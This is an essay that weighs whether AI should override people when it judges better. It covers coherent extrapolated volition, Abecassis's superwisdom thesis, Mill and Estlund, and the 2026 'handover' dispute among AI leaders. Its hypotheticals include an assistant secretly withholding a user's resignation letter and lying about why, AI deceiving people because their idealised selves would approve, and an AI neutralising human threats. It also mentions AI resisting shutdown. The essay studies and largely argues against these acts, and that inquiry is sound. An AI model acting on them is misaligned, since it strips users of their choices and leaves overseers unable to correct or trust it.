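The inventor Max Abecassis comes closest to the four-step argument. In *The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), written with Anthropic's model Claude, Abecassis argues that wisdom is part of intelligence, so an AI able to improve itself would necessarily become wise. Such an AI would have to tell better designs from worse ones. Abecassis thinks the same ability would show it what is valuable in art, nature and human life, and that it could not keep a goal that conflicted with this knowledge.

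On this view, a superintelligence would understand people better than they understand themselves and become their steward. Abecassis expects it to conclude that people flourish in small communities. He expects it to support small nations as well as isolated societies, which would range from villages of 500 to 5,000 people to networks of up to 100,000. He thinks the world's population of eight billion is far too large for this way of life and expects it to fall, partly through demographic change and voluntary migration.

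A reader of the post objected that recognising elegance is different from valuing it, citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Abecassis's example of hexagonal cells illustrates the problem. They cover a surface with about 7% less wall than square cells of equal area, though he puts the saving at 15%. Any competent AI could discover this, but the saving matters only to a builder who wants to use less material. The geometry gives no reason to want that, let alone to want people to live in villages. Psychologists who study wisdom are also less confident that it comes automatically. Johnson and Grossmann (2026) suggest fostering AI's wisdom, especially its ability to reflect on its own thinking.

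Abecassis also moves too quickly from predicting that AI would become a steward to claiming that it should. He says explicitly that the isolated societies are solutions a wise AI would discover, not human preferences it would adopt. Ruth may like living in a city of a million people, but the AI might conclude that she would flourish in a village. Abecassis doesn't clearly explain how she could challenge its judgment.

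In his follow-up post, *Superwisdom must emerge before superhuman AI*, Abecassis goes further and expects a wise AI to neutralise threats from humans and less sophisticated systems. He worries that AI trained on human writing inherits human flaws, so he favours training it from scratch on mathematics, physical laws and principles of optimisation. In the post's main example, AI systems were asked how to lay out a children's picture book, and they discussed reading direction and efficiency. Abecassis complains that they overlooked the adult holding the child, who draws the child closer by reaching across to point at a picture. But the example suggests that an AI trained his way would miss what he most wants it to see, because nothing in mathematics or physics would teach it that this gesture is also a hug.

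## The view that AI should do what people would want on reflection

Abecassis expects a wise AI to work out for itself how people should live. A rival view is that AI should take its aims from what people would want on reflection, instead of from their present orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what a superintelligence should do if its makers already knew how to give it a stable goal.

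### Fred and the two boxes

In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Even perfect knowledge of Fred's volition would not settle how to help him. His friend could tell him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him box B. She could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into it, or let him open the empty box so that he learns to choose more carefully. Yudkowsky doesn't rank these options. Telling him or opening the boxes leaves the choice to him, while handing him box B overrides his request. Moving the diamond gives him both the box he asked for and the diamond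 he wanted, but leaves him thinking that he guessed right. Similarly, Ruth's assistant might know that she would stay if she heard about the promotion, and still have to choose between telling her and holding back her letter.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, and he would have chosen it if he had known the facts. These reasons all apply to Fred, but they can conflict in other cases. If Ruth became a nurse and got used to it, she might never regret leaving, even though she would have stayed if she had known about the promotion.

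Fred's volition is harder to work out when the question is further from what he knows. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer from an island where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of study to answer, and the program he wrote might depend on how those years went. But even the present Fred, who has never seen a paperclip, would not want a machine that covered the solar system in them.

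### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an estimate of someone's volition. One is *spread*, which is how unpredictable the volition is. For example, a system might be able to predict only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

*Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another. Fred is muddled if he would complain about not getting a banana but would not want it once he had it. Ruth is muddled if she would be equally furious with the assistant for sending her letter and for holding it back.

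*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, they could not understand it.

In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision as a way to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates no one. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. To reach this conclusion, a system would have to know Fred's motives better than he does and predict which of his conflicting wishes would survive as he matured.

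### From Fred to everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster", had become more like the people they hope to be, and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal by Yudkowsky, the AI should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, because people would still prefer different ones.

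Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. He gives no formula, but if each member of the majority cared one unit and each member of the minority cared eight, the minority would outweigh the majority by 80 to 60 in a group of 100 people.

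The scheme requires extraordinary knowledge of people's minds. Yudkowsky imagines a model of each person detailed enough to show what would happen if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or matured for fifty years. The system would also have to predict how people would influence one another during that time. The wellbeing studies tested whether language models could estimate how satisfied people already were, which is much easier. Nobody could check a forecast of what Ruth would want after fifty more years of growth, because she would not have lived through them.

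Yudkowsky hopes that rough models of individuals might be enough if the system only has to estimate what whole populations would want. The system might, for example, be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. If each person had an 80% chance of agreeing, and the system's errors about different people were unrelated, it could reach that confidence for a group of only about 2,700. But errors are often similar across people, as they were in Powdthavee's wellbeing study. A system with a mistaken theory of how learning changes people would make the same mistake about everyone.

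More detailed simulations might themselves be people, a concern similar to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about models that could suffer. Yudkowsky accepts that avoiding such simulations could limit the system's accuracy or bias its results.

### The guards against paternalism

Yudkowsky is wary of people who claim to know what others really want. He thinks a human helping a friend should normally stop extrapolating once the friend would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helper should accept that. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant would defer to her.

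Another safeguard sets a higher bar for steering people towards something than for stopping them from doing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. The AI should also keep options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable. If its predictions are too chaotic, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

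These guards are weaker than they appear, because Yudkowsky applies the rule about friends only to humans: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him. This exemption has some logic, since a superintelligence might predict people far more reliably than a friend could and need not have evolved a taste for meddling. But Fred could not understand its predictions at long distance well enough to check them, so he would have to take them on trust.

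The greater freedom to say "stop" can also be paternalistic. It would protect Ruth from an AI that tried to move her to one of Abecassis's villages, but not from one that tried to block her resignation.

Later in the paper, Yudkowsky makes the rules about stopping and steering optional. He decides that they belong mainly with the rules of whatever society results, rather than in the AI's starting procedure, where they might make it too hard for humanity's extrapolated wishes to replace the programmers' design. He also says that a future self's predictable horror may outweigh a person's present decision, despite the distance between the two selves. The proposal therefore does not guarantee that a system much wiser than its users would be cautious about overriding them.

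A remaining safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the system off before it began operating permanently, but could not adjust the result to suit themselves. Yudkowsky points out that people in 1800 would have found much about the year 2000 horrifying, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might therefore block real moral progress by rejecting every outcome that shocked them, or approve a disaster after learning to ignore the shock.

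Yudkowsky hopes that people would take over through direct votes as they became wise enough. Until then, he would rather the AI did not argue with them or show its reasoning, because he wants people to develop their own philosophies. The AI would then not lecture people, but they would find its mistakes harder to notice.

### Conitzer's ants

Keeping an AI close to what people already understand also has drawbacks. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. The ants can't understand infectious disease, anteater farms or other planets. The paper tells the story through a series of fictional memoirs, each with different limits on what the humans do.

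| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| They carry out tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies collapse |
| They pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | They breed anteaters so that they can kill more |
| They study freely but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus but don't stop it |
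| They give the ants information but never intervene | They can't explain the infection, and the ants remain helpless |
| They use their knowledge, but only through actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| They do whatever protects the ants without changing the ant hill | They fill other planets with laboratories while the ants stay on Earth |

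Conitzer notes that the fourth case resembles Bengio's Scientist AI. An AI that only answers questions avoids many dangers, but its answers are useful only if people can understand them.

In the last memoir, a council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council's approach is close to coherent extrapolated volition, and Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer. To understand space travel, the ants would have to become very different creatures. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

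The example shows that strict obedience can leave a simpler mind to die of something its servant could easily cure, but it doesn't show that people will be in the ants' position. Unlike an ant, Ruth can understand that her manager put her name forward, and she can ask why the assistant thinks she should stay. People, again unlike ants, can also decide to trust a method they don't fully understand, as patients do when they agree to surgery.

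Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then still judge its proposals with effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, since human intelligence appeared so recently and people already struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively. If he is right, the case for going beyond people's present concepts is strongest for dangers like the fungus, which almost any ant would want to avoid, and much weaker for near-light travel.

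### Whether reflection would converge

Coherent extrapolated volition requires that people would agree on something important after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people's present agreement is a poor guide to whether they would. People with different values agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. But with enough technology, someone who values only pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values getting what they want might find that life almost worthless.

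Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart, they are less than 2 metres from each other after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people's moral views may be close now only because people have done so little moral reflection.

Yudkowsky expects reflection to bring people together in some respects, because many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning that more knowledge and thought would correct. People may also want to outgrow some of the impulses that divide them. He argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Forethought accepts that AI could clear up many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. But people would still start from different values, reflect in different ways, and perhaps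 consult AI advisers with different training.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the scheme does not need complete agreement. In an explanation quoted on LessWrong, an online forum, he says the AI should act only on the parts of people's reflective wishes that cohere and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. If nothing cohered, he would accept that humanity did not want anything in the required sense, and the system should stop. This answers the objection by giving the AI less to do. The AI might prevent an extinction that nearly everyone would oppose, but it would have little basis for choosing which kind of good life to promote. *Positive Alignment* treats the proposal as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

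### Choosing how to idealise people

The result may also depend on how the system idealises people. Ruth might reach one conclusion if she spent her imaginary year of reflection with nurses and another if she spent it with economists, even if she eventually heard the same arguments. The conditions that she "knew more" and "thought faster" don't specify the order in which she should learn things or which of her conflicting values should give way.

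Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to decide how the system extrapolates them. But the system needs a starting method to find out what those wishes are, and the programmers have to choose it. He admits that different starting methods might lead to different results, each the best by its own standard. He would accept this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is a sensible practical attitude, but it relies on a judgement of what is good, which the method was supposed to supply.

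The designers must also decide whose wishes count. Arbital proposes equal weight for everyone alive, partly because people might agree to such a simple rule before they know the result. A commenter replies that others could argue just as well for counting all creatures, for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to people who are more influential now.

Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone has equal weight, 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a list of rights because he thinks at least three of any ten he wrote down would be wrong. The Arbital article suggests a different safeguard, which is to approve or reject the result for everyone based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. This might stop a cruel majority, but it would give a small group a veto over humanity's future.

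A few malicious people could also exploit bargaining, as Thomas Cederborg showed for one method that Yudkowsky had considered. In this method, representatives of different views negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person, and every other possible dictator would create it, then the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. An ordinary person would prefer a future worth 0, so the malicious 1% could demand all of humanity's resources in return for not creating hell. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to make a random dictator the fallback in negotiations.

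### When people reject what their ideal selves want

Another objection is that learning changes what people care about, as well as helping them get it. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. The hunter might have become such a scientist with a different education, but it does not follow that he secretly wants to solve the puzzle.

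One reader of the post points out in reply that the system would ask the wiser self what the present self should want, not what the wiser self wants for itself, just as someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. This deals with changes of taste but not deeper changes of value. If the hunter's wiser self had become a vegetarian, he might advise the hunter to give up hunting, and the hunter might reasonably regard him as a stranger.

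A wiser self might also judge the present person's life too harshly. A commenter on the Arbital article discusses the worry that a perfect self would find ordinary life so limited that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the ideal self only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This limit would also make the ideal self easier to recognise, but it would remove some of the wisdom that was supposed to justify listening to it.

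*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI would deceive people because it had concluded that their idealised selves would approve. In Fred's case, that could mean secretly moving the diamond. The paper proposes that AI should always meet certain standards, including honesty and predictable rules, whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. Beyond those standards, the proposal leaves room for different values. The standards would stop the assistant from deceiving Ruth for her own good, but would not by themselves stop it from openly refusing to send her letter.

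Yudkowsky says that the AI would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to agree with it. He also says it would be built to replace itself or shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against the whole scheme. But if present people objected and their idealised selves did not, the system could carry on. Anyone who thinks people have a right to decide for themselves would find that hard to accept.

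### Why Yudkowsky would not try it first

Yudkowsky no longer recommends coherent extrapolated volition as the goal of the first advanced AI. The Arbital article suggests that the first one should carry out limited tasks, and that people might agree in advance to use coherent extrapolated volition for a second. An AI pursuing humanity's extrapolated wishes would have an open-ended goal, so its errors could spread further than those of an AI with limited tasks. It would also have to understand phrases such as "know more", which sound factual but depend on value judgements.

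MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also by Yudkowsky, says more bluntly that what such a system would have to learn is "far out of reach for our first try". He is hardly more hopeful about the main alternative, an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks this would conflict with a capable AI's tendency to protect its ability to reach its goals, although he considers it less unworkable than coherent extrapolated volition.

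Cederborg's objection seems to have deepened these doubts. In the 2023 addition, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the scheme. He added that people of present human intelligence probably should not try it, even with a long time to think it over.

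## The view that people should decide even when an AI knows better

Even if coherent extrapolated volition worked perfectly, and a machine could correctly tell Ruth what she would want after years of reflection, many people would still think that whether to resign is her decision. They could argue that knowing the right answer does not give anyone the right to impose it. They could also argue that running her own life is part of what makes Ruth's life go well, so taking a decision away from her does her some harm even if the choice made for her is a good one.

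### Being right and being in charge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving people free to decide. He held that the only good reason for using power over adults against their will is to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". By his reasoning, Ruth's friends may argue with her, plead with her or call her a fool, but they may not force her to stay at the firm.

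Mill discussed an apparent exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Ruth is a little like the man, since she doesn't know that her manager has put her name forward, but her assistant can tell her in one sentence and let her choose.

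One of Mill's reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. That reason would not apply to an AI that understood Ruth better than she understands herself. Mill also did not extend this freedom to children or to whole societies he considered backward, for which he thought despotism acceptable if it aimed at their improvement. An AI might place all of humanity in the same category, much as Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby does. But Mill's test was whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and Ruth still can even if an AI is cleverer than she is.

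In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know those answers better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". One can reply to someone who knows better, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, being better with money would not entitle Ruth's sister to move Ruth's savings. This objects directly to the third step of the argument for a guiding AI, that the better judge should have the greater say.

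Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He used this argument against Mill, who proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes. The educated, Estlund replied, might share biases that do more harm than their education does good, even if nobody can say what the biases are. A similar worry applies to AI systems that a few companies train on much the same text.

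The part about disagreement is weaker where anyone can check the results. If AI drivers crash far less often than people for ten years, it will be hard to reasonably dispute that they drive better. No comparable record could show that an AI is a better judge of how to live. And even undisputed skill doesn't give anyone authority over another person's life. Dentists need their patients' permission to drill, even though everyone agrees that dentists know more about teeth.

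### What a good override costs

Suppose the assistant secretly holds back the letter, Ruth stays, and staying turns out better for her in every other respect. Whether she has lost anything depends on what wellbeing is. *Positive Alignment* groups the main theories into four families.

Hedonists think wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On their view, running her own life is good for Ruth only because of how it makes her feel. If she found out about the override, she might be furious or lose confidence in her decisions. But if the assistant blamed a fault in the mail server and she never learned the truth, hedonism implies that the override would not make her worse off. Many philosophers see implications like this as a reason to reject hedonism. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He suggested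 that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not only to feel as if they had.

On desire theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Ruth wants a job she finds useful, but she probably also wants to choose it herself. The override frustrates that second desire whether or not she finds out. Some versions count only the desires she would have if well informed. If she learned about the promotion, she might no longer want to leave but still want to decide for herself. On these theories, how much people lose when an AI decides for them depends on what they want, so someone who is happy to let an AI choose her pension fund loses nothing.

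Objective-list theories treat certain things as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Autonomy is often on the list, along with close relationships and achievement. If it belongs there, the override harms Ruth even if she never discovers it and wouldn't have minded. But philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list, and if it includes only friendship, knowledge and pleasure, her loss of autonomy is not in itself a harm.

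Perfectionism, the remaining family of theories, holds that wellbeing is the excellent use of human capacities, including practical wisdom. Mill was close to this view when he argued that people exercise judgement only by making choices. By this standard, overriding one of Ruth's decisions would do her very little harm, but doing so for forty years could leave her unable to make hard decisions.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this changes the comparison. Suppose staying is worth 70 to Ruth and nursing 60, before counting who decides, and making the decision herself adds 4.

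| What happens | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| She hears the assistant's advice and leaves anyway | 64 |
| The assistant holds back the letter and she stays | 70 |
| The assistant persuades her with the facts and she stays | 74 |

Giving Ruth good advice that she accepts is better than overriding her. But if she would reject the advice, an AI concerned only with her wellbeing should hold back the letter, unless deciding for herself is worth more than 10. The wellbeing argument is therefore a reason against overriding people, but it can be outweighed. The legitimacy argument is meant to rule out overriding them altogether. On that argument, the assistant would not be entitled to act on this calculation even if hedonism were true and Ruth would never notice.

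### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about whether AI should ever take over decisions from people. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) reported that, according to her sources, it is widely thought at Anthropic that people ought to let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it.

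According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI reason that it will eventually cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harming themselves better than any human could, and that refusing to hand over control would then be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

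Leaders of rival companies had already attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency, control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though only some welcome it.

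Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the day the Axios report appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

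This is close to Estlund's argument. Amodei grants for the sake of argument that the autocrat would make better decisions, but denies that this would justify autocracy. So his objection would still apply even if Anthropic built an AI that governed extremely well.

Some of his earlier remarks are harder to fit with this. Mills notes that in a newspaper interview in February he said he wanted to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. The same year he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But Mills also quotes him as expecting many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His reply defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but left the others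 unexplained, though The Straits Times reported that it did not address his previous remarks.

In public, the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like everyone else's. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei on this.

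A more troubling criticism, which applies to all of them, is that AI companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. The blogger thezvi argues this in *Being Against Handoverism*, while accepting that Amodei's denial matches his public record. The only alternative that thezvi knows of and considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trusted AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in control. Thezvi replies that even this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. This criticism doesn't refute the argument from legitimacy, but people's right to decide is worth little if they lose the power to use it.

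### Governing and doing a task

In his reply, Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposes the first outright and has mixed views on the second, because automation could save many lives but also has drawbacks. He would consider limits where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision, or where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also urges caution about relying on AI for alignment research, since people may not be able to trust its work. He thinks people may want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better.

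Medical triage, or deciding which patients to treat first, falls between governing and doing a task. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed, two patients who need it, and an AI that accurately estimates each patient's chances.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance with the bed | Years of life expected after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 75-year-old | 20% | 70% | 10 |
| A 25-year-old | 50% | 90% | 55 |

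The bed would raise the 75-year-old's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the 25-year-old's by 40. A hospital that wants to save the most lives should therefore give it to the 75-year-old, but one that wants to save the most years of life should give it to the 25-year-old, who would gain an expected 22 years, compared with 5 for the 75-year-old. Unlike the task of estimating the chances, choosing between these goals is a small act of government, and better estimates would not settle it.

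An AI could do triage without governing if a health authority chose the rule in public and patients could challenge how the system applied it. Nurses already sort patients under protocols that others wrote. But if a hospital bought a system trained on past decisions and followed its rankings, the rule would in effect come from the training, and the staff might not know what it was.

Amodei said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and triage is plainly life-critical. But it also involves deciding whose life comes first, which his argument against autocracy seems to reserve for people. He could resolve this conflict by having AI make the estimates and a democratic process set the rule, though his post doesn't discuss such a case.

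The distinction also weakens as AI takes on more tasks. An AI that does triage under a clear rule isn't governing anyone. But if AI also handled benefit claims, school places, parole and loans, and filled gaps in the rules for each, it could shape people's lives as much as a government does without anyone having voted for it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep every formal power but have little idea how to use it.

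### What developers tell their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. Both describe how the companies want their models to behave, including towards someone in Ruth's position.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now | Point out consequences that users may have overlooked and help them reflect |
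| Autonomy | Respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives | Don't treat a guess about what users would eventually decide as their decision |
| Oversight | Don't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even for the sake of other values | Support correction and shutdown, and report disagreements openly |

The revised Spec directly addresses reflective preferences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the user think it over, but the user decides. Ruth's situation on Thursday night is almost exactly the same, so under the Spec the assistant would speak up and then do as she says. The model may also make some use of what it knows about a person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora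 tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets the user correct them.

OpenAI also addresses people who try to limit their own later choices. If a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, OpenAI says the model should check whether she means to drop her earlier rule. If she does, it should order the cake. So if Ruth had asked for a two-day delay on any resignation, the assistant would remind her of it, and she could cancel the delay immediately. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make their own rules inconvenient to undo. That seems right if autonomy includes making plans that hold through a temporary bad mood.

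Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models simply to obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has red lines against helping with critical and severe harms such as acts of violence, and thezvi reports that these are unchanged. Anthropic also has a few firm rules for very high stakes, but relies more on explaining its reasons and shaping Claude's character. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

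Anthropic and OpenAI emphasise different reasons for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's main reason for putting oversight first is that present models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that they fail to detect. That reason would weaken if researchers could reliably check a model's values. Anthropic expects to give its models more freedom as trust grows, but it urges extreme caution about granting AI power that people could not take back. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for everyone. This argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it would still apply if a model were proven wise.

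Both documents are statements of intent. OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An earlier audit, *SpecEval* by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), gives a rough idea of how large such gaps can be. It tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts and used developers' own models to judge whether the answers complied with the developers' published rules. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These models are now old, and some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

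### Seat belts and bad drivers

Critics point out that people already accept a good deal of paternalism. Many countries make drivers wear seat belts, require prescriptions for some medicines and make workers save for retirement. If the state may do this for people's own good, they see no clear reason why a much wiser AI may not.

Elected legislatures passed most of these laws and can repeal them. A car that wouldn't start until Ruth buckled her seat belt would be enforcing a public rule, not a judgment about her made by the car's software. But by the same reasoning, a legislature could require AI assistants to hold every resignation letter for two days, which supporters of this answer may not like. Mill would object, but Estlund's argument gives no reason to think the law illegitimate, and the wellbeing argument counts only weakly against such a short delay. The argument from legitimacy rules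 out an AI that overrides people on its own authority.

Bad decisions can also hurt people who had no part in them. Suppose a country's drivers kill 1,000 people a year and AI drivers would kill 200. Letting everyone keep driving would then cause 800 more deaths a year. Mill's principle doesn't protect these drivers, because he allowed power to be used to prevent harm to others. So people who defend human decisions can support a ban on human driving if a legitimate government imposes it.

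The question is harder when the government itself decides badly. Suppose an AI accurately predicts a flood, ministers ignore the prediction, and 5,000 people drown, including children who could not vote. Even if the AI could have ordered the evacuation itself, Amodei's "never" would have required it to hold back. Given a loss that large, someone could reasonably think that legitimacy usually, but not always, outweighs better results.

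Amodei's position has some support even here. Voters can remove ministers who ignored a warning, but they may not be able to remove an AI that has the power to overrule ministers. The AI would also still have that power the next time, when it might be wrong. Goertzel's plan for a global nanny suggests how much power an AI might need to protect people reliably. Estlund's theory supports Amodei only in part. He thinks democracy's authority rests partly on its tendency to make decent decisions. A government that did no better than a coin toss would therefore lose its claim to obedience, but the AI would not gain that claim merely by making better decisions.

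People might also vote to put an AI permanently in charge. Mill thought that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to end it. A permanent handover would raise the same problem for a whole society and also bind people not yet born.

### The role of an adviser

People who want AI to promote flourishing can accept much of this. *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from guidance that experts impose. Ruth might ask her assistant to help her act on her long-term goals when she is tired or upset. That is different from a company choosing her long-term goals and steering her towards them. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions, and the paper's approach allows for that.

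The paper leaves open which values such systems should promote, who should choose those values and how users can meaningfully consent. It also leaves open how developers could train a system to support people's growth without flattering them, manipulating them or giving everyone the same lecture.

Consent is especially hard to judge if the guidance works. Suppose Ruth agrees to let the assistant steer her towards a calmer life. Three years later she has fewer ambitions, likes it that way and renews the arrangement. She may be sincere, but the assistant helped produce the preferences behind her decision. Regular breaks from the guidance would give her something to compare it with, although they would not restore the preferences she had when she first agreed.

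Deciding who should choose the AI's values is just as hard. *Positive Alignment* favours many centres of oversight rather than a single company or moral authority, with communities adapting AI to their own values. This would reduce the power of AI companies but could increase the power of whoever speaks for each community. If Ruth's employer or church chose the values, she might need protection from it as much as from OpenAI.

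In the paper's comparison, people go to a lawyer or doctor for better judgement but make the final choice themselves. An AI adviser could play the same role in politics. Amodei's post describes AI that helps citizens find common ground and settle conflicts while people still make the decisions.

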